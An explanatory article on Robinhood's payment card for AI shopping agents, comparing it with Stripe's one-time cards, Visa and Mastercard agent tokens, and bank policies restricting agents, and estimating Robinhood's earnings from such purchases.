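The simplest method is for the agent to state its name, as Amazon requires. Unfortunately, any program can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, a newer method that some bot detection companies have begun to use, adds a digital signature:

1. The agent's developer creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request it sends to the shop's website.
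3. The shop, or the security company that protects its site, checks the signature with the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop knows whose agent it is and can decide whether to let it in.

A scalper can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature without the secret key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this method. According to a description cited in *aCAPTCHA* (2026), the protocol lets shops identify registered agents and link them to particular consumers. A shop could then treat the agent as acting for a returning customer, which would partly address its concern about losing contact with the customer.

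In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, were still developing another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Hong quotes Sierra as saying it covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company on tasks "from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage." Unlike Visa's protocol, which focuses on commerce, Poppy is also meant for other errands.

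A signature, like Google's signed mandates, doesn't show that the agent is buying what the customer wanted. A shop can also recognize an agent and still refuse it. *FP-Agent* points out that voluntary identification doesn't help with agents that don't identify themselves. Agents have little reason to identify themselves while shops turn away those that do.

Robinhood's card does not appear to use any of these signals. The company's product page and support article don't mention the Trusted Agent Protocol or any other way of identifying an agent to a shop. Because the agent contacts the shop directly, Robinhood can't sign the agent's requests. Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer could have its agent sign them, whichever card the customer uses. Without a signature, the shop sees an automated visitor and, if the visitor reaches the checkout, an ordinary Visa number.

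## How does Robinhood's card compare with other ways for agents to pay?

Robinhood's agent card is safer than giving an agent the number of the customer's main card, but some rivals offer tighter control over the price an agent pays. Stripe, for example, can give an agent a card number that works for one purchase of a fixed amount. Visa and Mastercard have systems that tie a payment to a particular agent. Robinhood's card is most useful when nobody is awake to approve the purchase. It also comes from a bank that expects agents to use it, while JPMorgan Chase reportedly blocks agents that pay with its customers' card numbers.

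### Four ways to pay for the same shoes

Suppose an agent has found the right shoes for $300, including tax and delivery. It could pay for them in four ways.

#### The primary card's number

The customer can paste an ordinary credit card number into the conversation. The agent enters it at checkout with the expiry date and security code, and can then use the same details to buy something else. The bank doesn't know what the customer asked for, so it will probably approve a mistaken $480 charge.

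An agent can use the customer's regular card number at any shop that accepts the card and allows the agent, unless the customer's bank blocks the payment. This is also the riskiest number to have stolen, because a thief could try to spend all the available credit.

#### A reusable card with a monthly limit

Robinhood's agent card works at online shops that take Visa, and the shops don't need a special arrangement with Robinhood. Its monthly limit reduces the damage if the card details leak, but it can't enforce an agreed price for a particular item.

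#### A card or token for one purchase

Stripe offers one-time payments through Link, a digital wallet in which people save their cards and bank accounts. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a post on Stripe's website, describes the process:

1. The customer signs in to Link and gives the agent access to the wallet.
2. The agent finds the shoes and sends Link a spend request, with an explanation of the purchase.
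3. Link notifies the customer, who approves or refuses the request on the web or in the Link app.
4. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token.
5. The agent uses it to pay, and the money comes from a card or bank account in the customer's wallet.

The one-time card has an ordinary card number, so the agent can enter it in a shop's payment form. Shops whose systems can take payment directly from software can instead accept a Shared Payment Token, Stripe's substitute for a card number. Stripe can restrict either one by amount, currency and shop. The agent never gets the details of the customer's own card, and a thief who finds the one-time number after the purchase can't use it.

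An agent with a card for $300 can't pay $480. But the agent also writes the spend request, so if it has misunderstood the customer's price condition, it may ask for a $480 card. The customer then has to notice that mistake, or a wrong size, before approving the request.

The bigger drawback is the wait for approval. When Stripe launched the wallet, customers had to approve every request, so an agent that found the shoes in a 3 a.m. sale couldn't buy them until the customer woke up. Stripe planned to add spending limits and let customers choose when an agent could act without approval, which would bring Link closer to Robinhood's card.

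A one-time card can also fail when a shop adds charges late in checkout. If the agent requests $300 and the shop adds $12 for delivery on the last page, the charge may exceed the approved amount. The agent should therefore find the final total before making the request.

Stripe's Link could reach far more people than Robinhood's card, since Hill puts Link's customer base at more than 200 million consumers. Most of them may never connect an agent, but Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken the lead in payments for assistants such as Instinct and Meta's Muse, and that this worries the big card companies.

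#### A token tied to a registered agent

Visa and Mastercard use their own payment tokens, which replace the card number and can be restricted to one shop, agent, amount or purchase. Apple Pay already does something similar by giving the shop a substitute for the card number.

Visa announced its program for AI agents, now called Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. Its partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity and the French company Mistral. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said at the time that agents were getting good at finding products but had "tremendous trouble on payments", as O'Brien reported in *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries* (2025). The agents often told customers to buy the item themselves.

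Mastercard launched its equivalent, Agent Pay, the same year. It planned to enable the service for all its US cardholders by 28 November 2025, with Citi and U.S. Bank as the first bank partners, according to American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*.

In outline, a purchase with one of these tokens works like this:

1. The AI company registers its agent with Visa or Mastercard.
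2. The customer links a card to the agent and sets conditions, such as a spending limit.
3. The card network creates a token for the agent to use in place of the card number.
4. The agent pays the shop with the token.
5. The network matches the token to the customer's card and asks the issuer to authorize the charge.

The network carries the payment message, so it can compare the charge with any conditions attached to the token. It could reject a $480 charge on a token with a $300 limit before the bank considers it. A stolen token should also be of little use if it works only for one agent or one purchase.

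Richard Crone, a payments consultant, told American Banker that Agent Pay can launch without shops agreeing to accept it. But the AI company has to take part, which could exclude someone who runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home. Robinhood's card works with any agent that supports MCP, even if the agent's developer has no deal with Visa.

Visa's program can also give an agent more data than Robinhood does. With the customer's consent, the agent can receive a history of past card purchases, which Perplexity said it would use to improve recommendations. With Robinhood, the agent can view only the purchases it made with its own card.

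#### Where each design stops a mistake

The figures in the table are for a hypothetical customer with $8,000 of available credit, a $500 monthly limit on the Robinhood card and manual approval turned off. The last column shows how much a thief could spend with a card number stolen just after the $300 purchase.

| How the agent pays | What the agent gets | Where it works | If the agent tries to pay $480 instead | What a thief could spend |
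|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary card | The customer's main card number | Shops that take the card, unless the bank blocks agents | Probably goes through | Up to $7,700 |
| Robinhood's agent card | A separate, reusable number | Online shops that take Visa | Goes through | Up to $200 before the limit resets |
| Stripe's one-time card | A number for one purchase | Online shops that take cards | Fails if the card is for $300 | Nothing |
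| Visa or Mastercard token | A token for that agent | Potentially any shop in the network, but only with participating agents | Should fail if the token has a $300 limit | Little or nothing |

The customer should get the money back after a theft in all four cases, but only after spotting the charge and disputing it.

None of the four methods can check that the agent is buying the right item, such as shoes in the correct size. For a purchase that can wait for approval, Stripe's one-time card is probably the best choice available to an ordinary shopper, because the agent can't exceed the approved amount and the number can't be used again. Robinhood's card is better for purchases that can't wait, such as sneaker releases and last-minute restaurant tables. A token with a firm price limit and no need for approval would be better than both, if the customer's bank and agent supported it.

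Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate offer businesses corporate cards that their agents can use to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors, according to *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. The small business owner in Robinhood's launch examples might be better off with one of these cards, since the Gold Card's agreement allows only personal purchases. Stripe also sells Issuing for agents, a service that lets companies design their own agent cards, set permissions for each card and add fraud checks at authorization.

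### What happened to ChatGPT's Instant Checkout?

In late 2025, before Robinhood launched its card, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT search for an item and buy it from a limited group of shops. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that the service was prone to errors and that few shops adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. OpenAI retired it in March 2026.

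OpenAI would have charged the shop $12 on the $300 shoes. If the shop makes a 10% profit on shoes, it earns $30 on that pair, and OpenAI would have taken two-fifths of that. The shop might accept this for a customer it would otherwise never have reached, but not for someone who would have bought the shoes from its website anyway.

OpenAI and Visa took a different approach. On 10 June 2026, two weeks after Robinhood's launch, Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, so that users could link a Visa card and have ChatGPT buy things at potentially any shop that accepts Visa. OpenAI supplies the agent, and Visa handles payment authorization and fraud monitoring. In Forestell's example, a customer asks for wireless headphones for less than $150, and ChatGPT finds a pair and buys it.

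This solves the problem of too few shops, but perhaps not the fee. Visa and OpenAI did not disclose the financial terms or say what shops and customers would pay.

Visa promised spending limits, mandatory approvals and lists of approved shops. Robinhood doesn't offer such a list, which would be a simple defense against fake shops. A customer who allowed only Nike and two big shoe retailers wouldn't have to rely on the agent to recognize a scam.

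Visa expected most customers to approve each purchase at first. Forestell suggested that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" A customer who says yes takes about the same risk as a Robinhood customer who turns off manual approval, though the other limits may still reduce it.

Forestell also said that Visa would apply essentially the same dispute rules as for other purchases, asking whether the customer intended to make the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, like that of the $480 shoes, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." He said Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems. Those changes might create a record of the customer's instruction, which Robinhood's card doesn't obviously do, but he did not say who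 would pay if the problem happened anyway.

The Gold Card is a Visa card, so a Robinhood customer might be able to link it directly to ChatGPT instead of using an agent card. It is unclear whether Coastal takes part in Visa's program. If it does, the agent card would mainly appeal to people who use other agents or want a separate number with its own monthly limit.

The deal is more awkward for banks. Crone said that completing the payment inside ChatGPT is very valuable to OpenAI because the customer never has to leave. But customers may then open ChatGPT instead of their bank's app, and the bank could lose touch with them, as Daniela Hawkins of the consulting firm Capco warned in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

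### What do the banks allow?

Banks treat agents that log in to customers' accounts differently from agents that pay shops by card. Several large banks forbid agents from logging in. JPMorgan is the strictest on card payments by agents, of the banks whose card policies have been reported.

#### Logging in to an account

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. He told analysts that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", Hong reported. JPMorgan still lets customers share account data through approved open banking services without handing over their passwords.

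Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab announced similar restrictions in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Like JPMorgan, all three still let authorized services read customers' balances.

The security argument is strong because an agent with a customer's password may be able to see every account and transfer the savings, and a transfer is often harder to reverse than a card purchase. Banks also struggle to tell whether an agent is following its owner's instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, which cites Axios. Customers who share their login details with an agent often break their bank's rules.

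Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The bank wants a person to approve payments before money leaves an account, and it is working with agent developers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money that an agent has moved.

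Critics can point to the banks' financial motive. Many Americans keep money in checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move it to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that found JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

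Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, called this fear greatly exaggerated. He pointed out that accounts with better rates have long existed and that customers can already switch online, according to CFi.CN's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But people often don't bother to switch, and an agent would do it for them. The banks probably have both motives. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests they take the risks seriously too.

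Robinhood's agent card avoids most of the security problem because the agent doesn't need the customer's password and can't move money between accounts. According to CFi.CN, Schwab plans something similar: outside agents could connect through an MCP server to read balances and investment research, but not make transfers.

#### Paying with a card

Dimon's October statement was about accounts. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan also blocks agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given them the card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's summary of the story, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). So agents shop with cards from two of the banks that keep them out of accounts.

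Fraud and liability are more likely reasons for JPMorgan's card policy than a wish to keep deposits. A credit card purchase doesn't take money out of a checking account, and the bank normally earns a fee on it. But when a card number is used from an unfamiliar computer at a shop the customer has never visited, the buyer may be either an agent or a thief. The bank also has to handle the dispute if a purchase goes wrong, and banks have worried about fraud claims from agents' purchases.

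JPMorgan also wants common rules. In Tearsheet's *J.P. Morgan Payments’ Michael Lozanoff on why agentic commerce can’t scale*, Michael Lozanoff of the bank's payments business called for "clear ways for agents to identify themselves and transact safely" and for shared approaches to risk, data and liability, none of which a typed card number provides.

The argument against JPMorgan's block is that customers should be free to decide who does their shopping. The bank already lets them enter their card number on any website, including bad ones. Customers who want to use an agent can also switch to another bank's card, in which case JPMorgan loses business and the customers are no better protected than before.

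Crone estimated that banks that stay out of agent payments risk a 5% to 15% fall in new accounts. He advises companies on payments, so he has some interest in making delay sound dangerous, and he made the estimate in 2025, before much evidence existed. Bain, a consulting firm, makes a similar case in *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out*. Its research found that people still prefer to pay by credit or debit card when they shop with AI, and it suggests that banks could profit by offering protection for purchases made by agents. Such protection could cover an agent buying the wrong shoes, which the law probably doesn't.

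JPMorgan seems open to shopping agents in principle. On 7 December, The Information reported that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). A direct connection would let JPMorgan decide which agents may use its cards and on what terms. Robinhood has offered its customers an approved connection since May, though it is much less selective about which agents can use it.

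For now, Chase customers can't connect their cards directly to Instinct or Muse. They can give the agent their card number, in which case JPMorgan may block the payment, or add the card to a wallet such as Stripe's Link, according to Yicai's *摩根大通洽谈AI企业，实现个人智能体直接调用银行卡支付* (2026), a Chinese news brief. With Link, the shop charges a one-time card from Stripe, and the money then comes from the Chase card. JPMorgan presumably sees a payment involving Link instead of an agent entering a Chase number at an unknown shop, which may be why these purchases can go through.

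### Why does Stripe's one-time card cost shops more?

Merchants complain that Stripe's one-time card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to the Journal.

The extra cost comes mainly from interchange, a fee that the shop's bank pays the card issuer on each purchase and normally passes on to the shop. Card networks set different rates for different kinds of card, and a commercial card, meant for business spending, usually has a higher rate than a basic consumer card. The payment system identifies the kind of card from the first digits of its number.

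Suppose a shop pays a fee of 2% on consumer cards and 3% on commercial cards, though real rates vary. On the $300 shoes, it would pay $6 if the customer used a consumer card and $9 if the customer's agent used a commercial one. The shop's owner would have reason to feel cheated, because the customer, the shoes and the price are the same. The extra $3 is still much less than the $12 that OpenAI would have charged through Instant Checkout.

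Stripe's card probably counts as commercial because Link's wallet for agents runs, as Hill explains, on Stripe Issuing, a service that companies use to create cards. If the customer's wallet draws on a credit card, that second charge also carries a fee, and Stripe may need the higher interchange from the first charge to help cover it.

The arrangement could discourage shops from accepting agents, and many already block them. A Shared Payment Token might avoid the extra cost because the agent doesn't need a separate card number, but it works only at shops that can accept one. Direct connections between banks and agents could also avoid this cost, because the shop would charge the customer's own consumer card.

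Robinhood has not said how the card networks classify its agent card, but it is very probably a consumer card, because the number belongs to the customer's own Gold account, which is for personal purchases. If it is a consumer card, a shop should pay the same fee whether the customer or the agent uses it. That fee may be higher than for a basic card, because cards with generous rewards often cost shops more. A shop that has taken a payment from an agent card could check the category with its payment processor.

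## Who uses the card, and what does Robinhood gain?

More than a million people hold a Gold Card and could in principle give an AI agent a card of its own. Robinhood doesn't appear to have published how many have done so, or how much their agents spend. It probably makes little or nothing on the purchases, because it pays customers 3% back and most likely collects less than that from shops. It gains more if the card leads people to subscribe to Robinhood Gold, borrow, or move more of their money to Robinhood.

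### How many people could use it?

The Gold Card was growing fast before agents could use it. On an earnings call in November 2025, Robinhood (2025) reported more than half a million cardholders, five times as many as at the start of the year, and more than $8 billion in annual spending.

Roberts put the number of cardholders at about 700,000 when the agent card launched in May 2026. That figure was probably out of date, because Robinhood's *Revenues up 15% year-over-year to $1.07 billion* reported more than 800,000 for April. On 29 July, Robinhood's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that the card had passed 1 million customers and $17 billion in annualized purchases (recent spending scaled up to a full year), or about $17,000 per cardholder.

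The number of people who could easily use an agent card is much smaller, because the set-up suits technically minded early adopters.

Robinhood also still limits who can get a Gold Card. It had 4.8 million Gold subscribers in July, so only about one in five had the card. Subscribers rose to 5.2 million by the end of September (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*). In October, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that the card was still on limited release, according to *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (智通财经, 2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call. In their prepared remarks, executives said the amount cardholders owe had reached a record, but they gave no new count of cardholders.

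### How many people do use it?

Robinhood has disclosed much more about agents that trade than about agents that shop. In its July results, it reported nearly 100,000 Agentic Trading accounts holding more than $100 million, but it gave the Gold Card's customer and purchase figures without mentioning agents. On that day's call, Tenev and the finance chief, Shiv Verma, again gave figures for the Gold Card as a whole (Robinhood, 2026). In October, Tenev said customers had more than $250 million in agentic accounts, but the prepared remarks still included no figure for agent cards.

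Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened "agentic accounts". This widely reported figure counts trading accounts. The article is about trading, and the figure fits the nearly 100,000 trading accounts that Robinhood had counted in July. An agent card doesn't need a new account, so the figure doesn't show how many customers use the card.

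Roberts also reported that agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. Those can't be card purchases either, because all Gold Card purchases come to about $47 million a day, and 30 million of them would average less than $1.60 each. The figure is high even for trading, at about 200 transactions a day for each of the 150,000 customers, so it very likely includes requests for prices and other data.

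Robinhood had 28.7 million customers with funded accounts at the end of September, and about 0.5% of them had opened an agentic trading account. As a rough guess, if the same share of a million Gold cardholders had set up an agent card, the card would have about 5,000 users.

The true number could easily be several times higher or lower. It could be higher because Gold cardholders already pay for a subscription and may be keener to try new features, and they don't have to deposit money to create a card. But most people come to Robinhood to trade, and agents can use a brokerage that invites them to connect more easily than a shop that blocks them.

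Robinhood hasn't published a figure for card use, which is weak evidence that uptake is low. The company published a trading figure within about two months of launch, and it would probably have published an impressive card figure too. But investors care more about trading, which brings in most of Robinhood's revenue, so executives may have left the card out for lack of time. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026) lists Tenev's plans from the October call as everyday banking, easy payments, and agents that help customers understand investments and trade, with no mention of shopping agents.

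### What does Robinhood earn from a $300 purchase?

Suppose an agent buys a $300 pair of shoes and the customer pays the card bill in full and on time. The main income from the purchase is interchange, assumed here to be 2.5%, a plausible rate for an American card with generous rewards.

- The shop's bank pays $7.50 in interchange.
- The customer earns $9 in cash back.
- Robinhood and Coastal, taken together, are $1.50 short.

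At a rate of 2%, Robinhood and Coastal would be $3 short, and they would need 3% just to cover the cash back. The example leaves out fraud, customer support and Visa's own charges, all of which make the result worse. It also treats the two companies as one business, though they have to divide the income and costs.

The result is probably the same whether the customer or the agent typed in the card number.

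Over a year, the subscription helps. The Gold Card has no annual fee of its own, as Bloomberg Government's *Robinhood Adds $695 ‘Actual’ Platinum Card to Compete With Amex* (2026) notes, but the required Gold subscription brings in $50 a year. For an average cardholder who spends $17,000 and never pays interest, the figures look like this:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Interchange, assuming 2.5% | $425 |
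| Gold subscription | $50 |
| Cash back at 3% | −$510 |
| Result before interest and other costs | −$35 |

On these assumptions, the subscription covers the shortfall only up to $10,000 of spending a year. Above that, Robinhood loses money on every purchase by a customer who always pays in full. The table makes the card look slightly better for Robinhood than it is, because some cardholders would have paid for Gold anyway to get its other benefits.

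An average cardholder gets $510 back for a $50 subscription, a gain of $460. That is $120 more than they would get from a free card that pays 2% back, but someone who spends less than $5,000 a year would be better off with the free card.

#### Interest

Robinhood therefore needs some customers to borrow. Its net interest revenue from the card was $32 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $10 million a year earlier, according to *Robinhood Markets, Inc. HOOD Credit card, net*, a page from the data service OpenCapital. Across about 800,000 cardholders, that is $40 each for the quarter, or $160 a year, which would turn the $35 shortfall in the table into a $125 surplus.

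Few cardholders pay the average interest, because many pay none and others pay a great deal. If a customer left the $300 for the shoes unpaid for one month at an assumed 24% a year, the interest would be about $6, four times the shortfall on the purchase.

Coastal lends the money at checkout, but Robinhood Credit can buy the amounts cardholders owe under an agreement between the two companies, according to *NOTE 11* to Robinhood's accounts. A company that buys such debts normally collects the interest and takes the loss when a customer doesn't pay.

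Those losses could be large. Robinhood set aside $36 million for credit losses in the first quarter, slightly more than the card's net interest revenue. In the second quarter it set aside $56 million, twice as much as a year earlier. Both figures cover the whole company, and the results don't show how much comes from the card. A fast-growing lender also looks less profitable than a mature one because it has to set aside money for new loans before it has collected much interest on them. Even so, defaults and the cost of funding the loans probably reduce the $125 surplus considerably.

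#### A $100 million business

In July, Robinhood listed the card among its businesses with more than $100 million in annualized revenue. That is about $100 per cardholder, or 0.6% of purchases. Interchange of 2.5% on $17 billion of purchases would alone be $425 million, so the $100 million must be what remains after Robinhood subtracts cash back, Coastal's share, or both.

It is also a little odd that Robinhood added the card to the list only when it reported the second quarter, since interest of $32 million a quarter already comes to $128 million a year. One explanation is that cash back costs more than interchange brings in, as in the $300 example, and interest has to make up the difference. But Robinhood may instead define the business differently from the line in its accounts.

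### Do agents add spending or only move it?

If the customer would have bought the shoes anyway with the primary Gold Card, the agent's purchase changes nothing for Robinhood, because the same $300 is charged to the same account under a different card number.

If the customer would otherwise have used another bank's card or not bought the shoes at all, Robinhood gains $300 in purchase volume and, on the assumptions above, loses $1.50 unless the customer pays interest. An extra purchase is most likely with the errands Robinhood advertised, such as getting a restaurant table or concert ticket that would have gone to somebody else. An agent can also reduce spending by finding the shoes for $260 instead of $295, which lowers both the shop's revenue and Robinhood's interchange.

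The published totals can't distinguish between these cases. Average spending per cardholder rose from about $16,000 in November 2025 to about $17,000 in July 2026, but the agent card had existed for only two months by then, and Robinhood rounds the figures. A convincing test would compare people who created an agent card with similar cardholders who didn't. It would cover all of their Gold Card purchases before and after, because looking only at the agent card would count moved spending as new.

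The amounts are probably too small to notice anyway. If 5,000 customers each let an agent spend $200 a month, the total would be $12 million a year, or 0.07% of the Gold Card's purchases. With ten times as many users, it would be 0.7%. Roberts suggested at launch that Robinhood's cardholders could meaningfully increase the volume of payments by agents, but there were so few such payments to begin with that they could do so without mattering much to Robinhood's revenue.

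More plausibly, the feature helps Robinhood attract or keep customers. Robinhood wants to turn people who arrive for one product into Gold subscribers and then sell them other products, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Takes an Option Out on Owning Customer Transactions*. Management told investors that 40% to 50% of new customers subscribe, whichever product brought them in. In October, Tenev described banking and credit as big bets for making Gold more valuable, and said Robinhood was working on ways to offer them in its main app when they seem to suit a customer.

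A programmer who gets a Gold Card because it works with Claude Code might later move savings and investments to Robinhood, which would earn the company far more than the interchange on a pair of shoes. It's hard to say how often this happens. The 3% cash back is a much more obvious reason to get the card, and the number of cardholders was already rising quickly before May.

Robinhood also has a defensive reason to offer the card. If people come to shop mainly through ChatGPT or Muse, the card they connect first may get most of their spending. Robinhood already had virtual cards, so adding an agent option was probably a cheap way to prepare for that.

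### Do people want an agent to pay?

Many people who use AI to shop have no use for an agent card. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare running shoes and then pays on the shop's website has used AI only for the search. Surveys of whether people "use AI for shopping" count this person together with someone who lets an agent buy shoes unsupervised. To be relevant to Robinhood's card, a survey would need to measure whether people would let the software complete the payment, and whether they would want to approve it first.

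Some of the evidence that companies cite for demand doesn't measure whether people want AI agents to complete purchases for them. Bain found that people prefer credit and debit cards when they shop with AI, which concerns only how they want to pay. Stripe's 200 million Link customers have saved a payment method, but most did so to speed up their own purchases. Visa expects shoppers to gradually stop checking purchases, but it earns money when agents use its cards. Bain sells advice to banks, which is easier when demand seems about to rise sharply.

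People's past behavior is better evidence than what they say they might do. The failure of ChatGPT's Instant Checkout is weak evidence of what customers want, though, because its errors and the shortage of shops could explain it even if customers liked the idea.

Robinhood's trading accounts are a more encouraging sign. Customers had to move money into them deliberately, and more than 150,000 had opened one within about four months, even though the early version required some technical skill. In July, the accounts held an average of about $1,000, so the typical customer was probably experimenting with a modest sum. These customers were already comfortable taking risks with money on a trading app, and many presumably enjoy setting up software. Ordinary shoppers may be less patient with the setup.

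Two figures on the card would be most useful. The number of agent cards with at least one purchase in the past month would show how many people let an agent pay, and the share of those purchases that went through without manual approval would show how often they trust it to pay alone.
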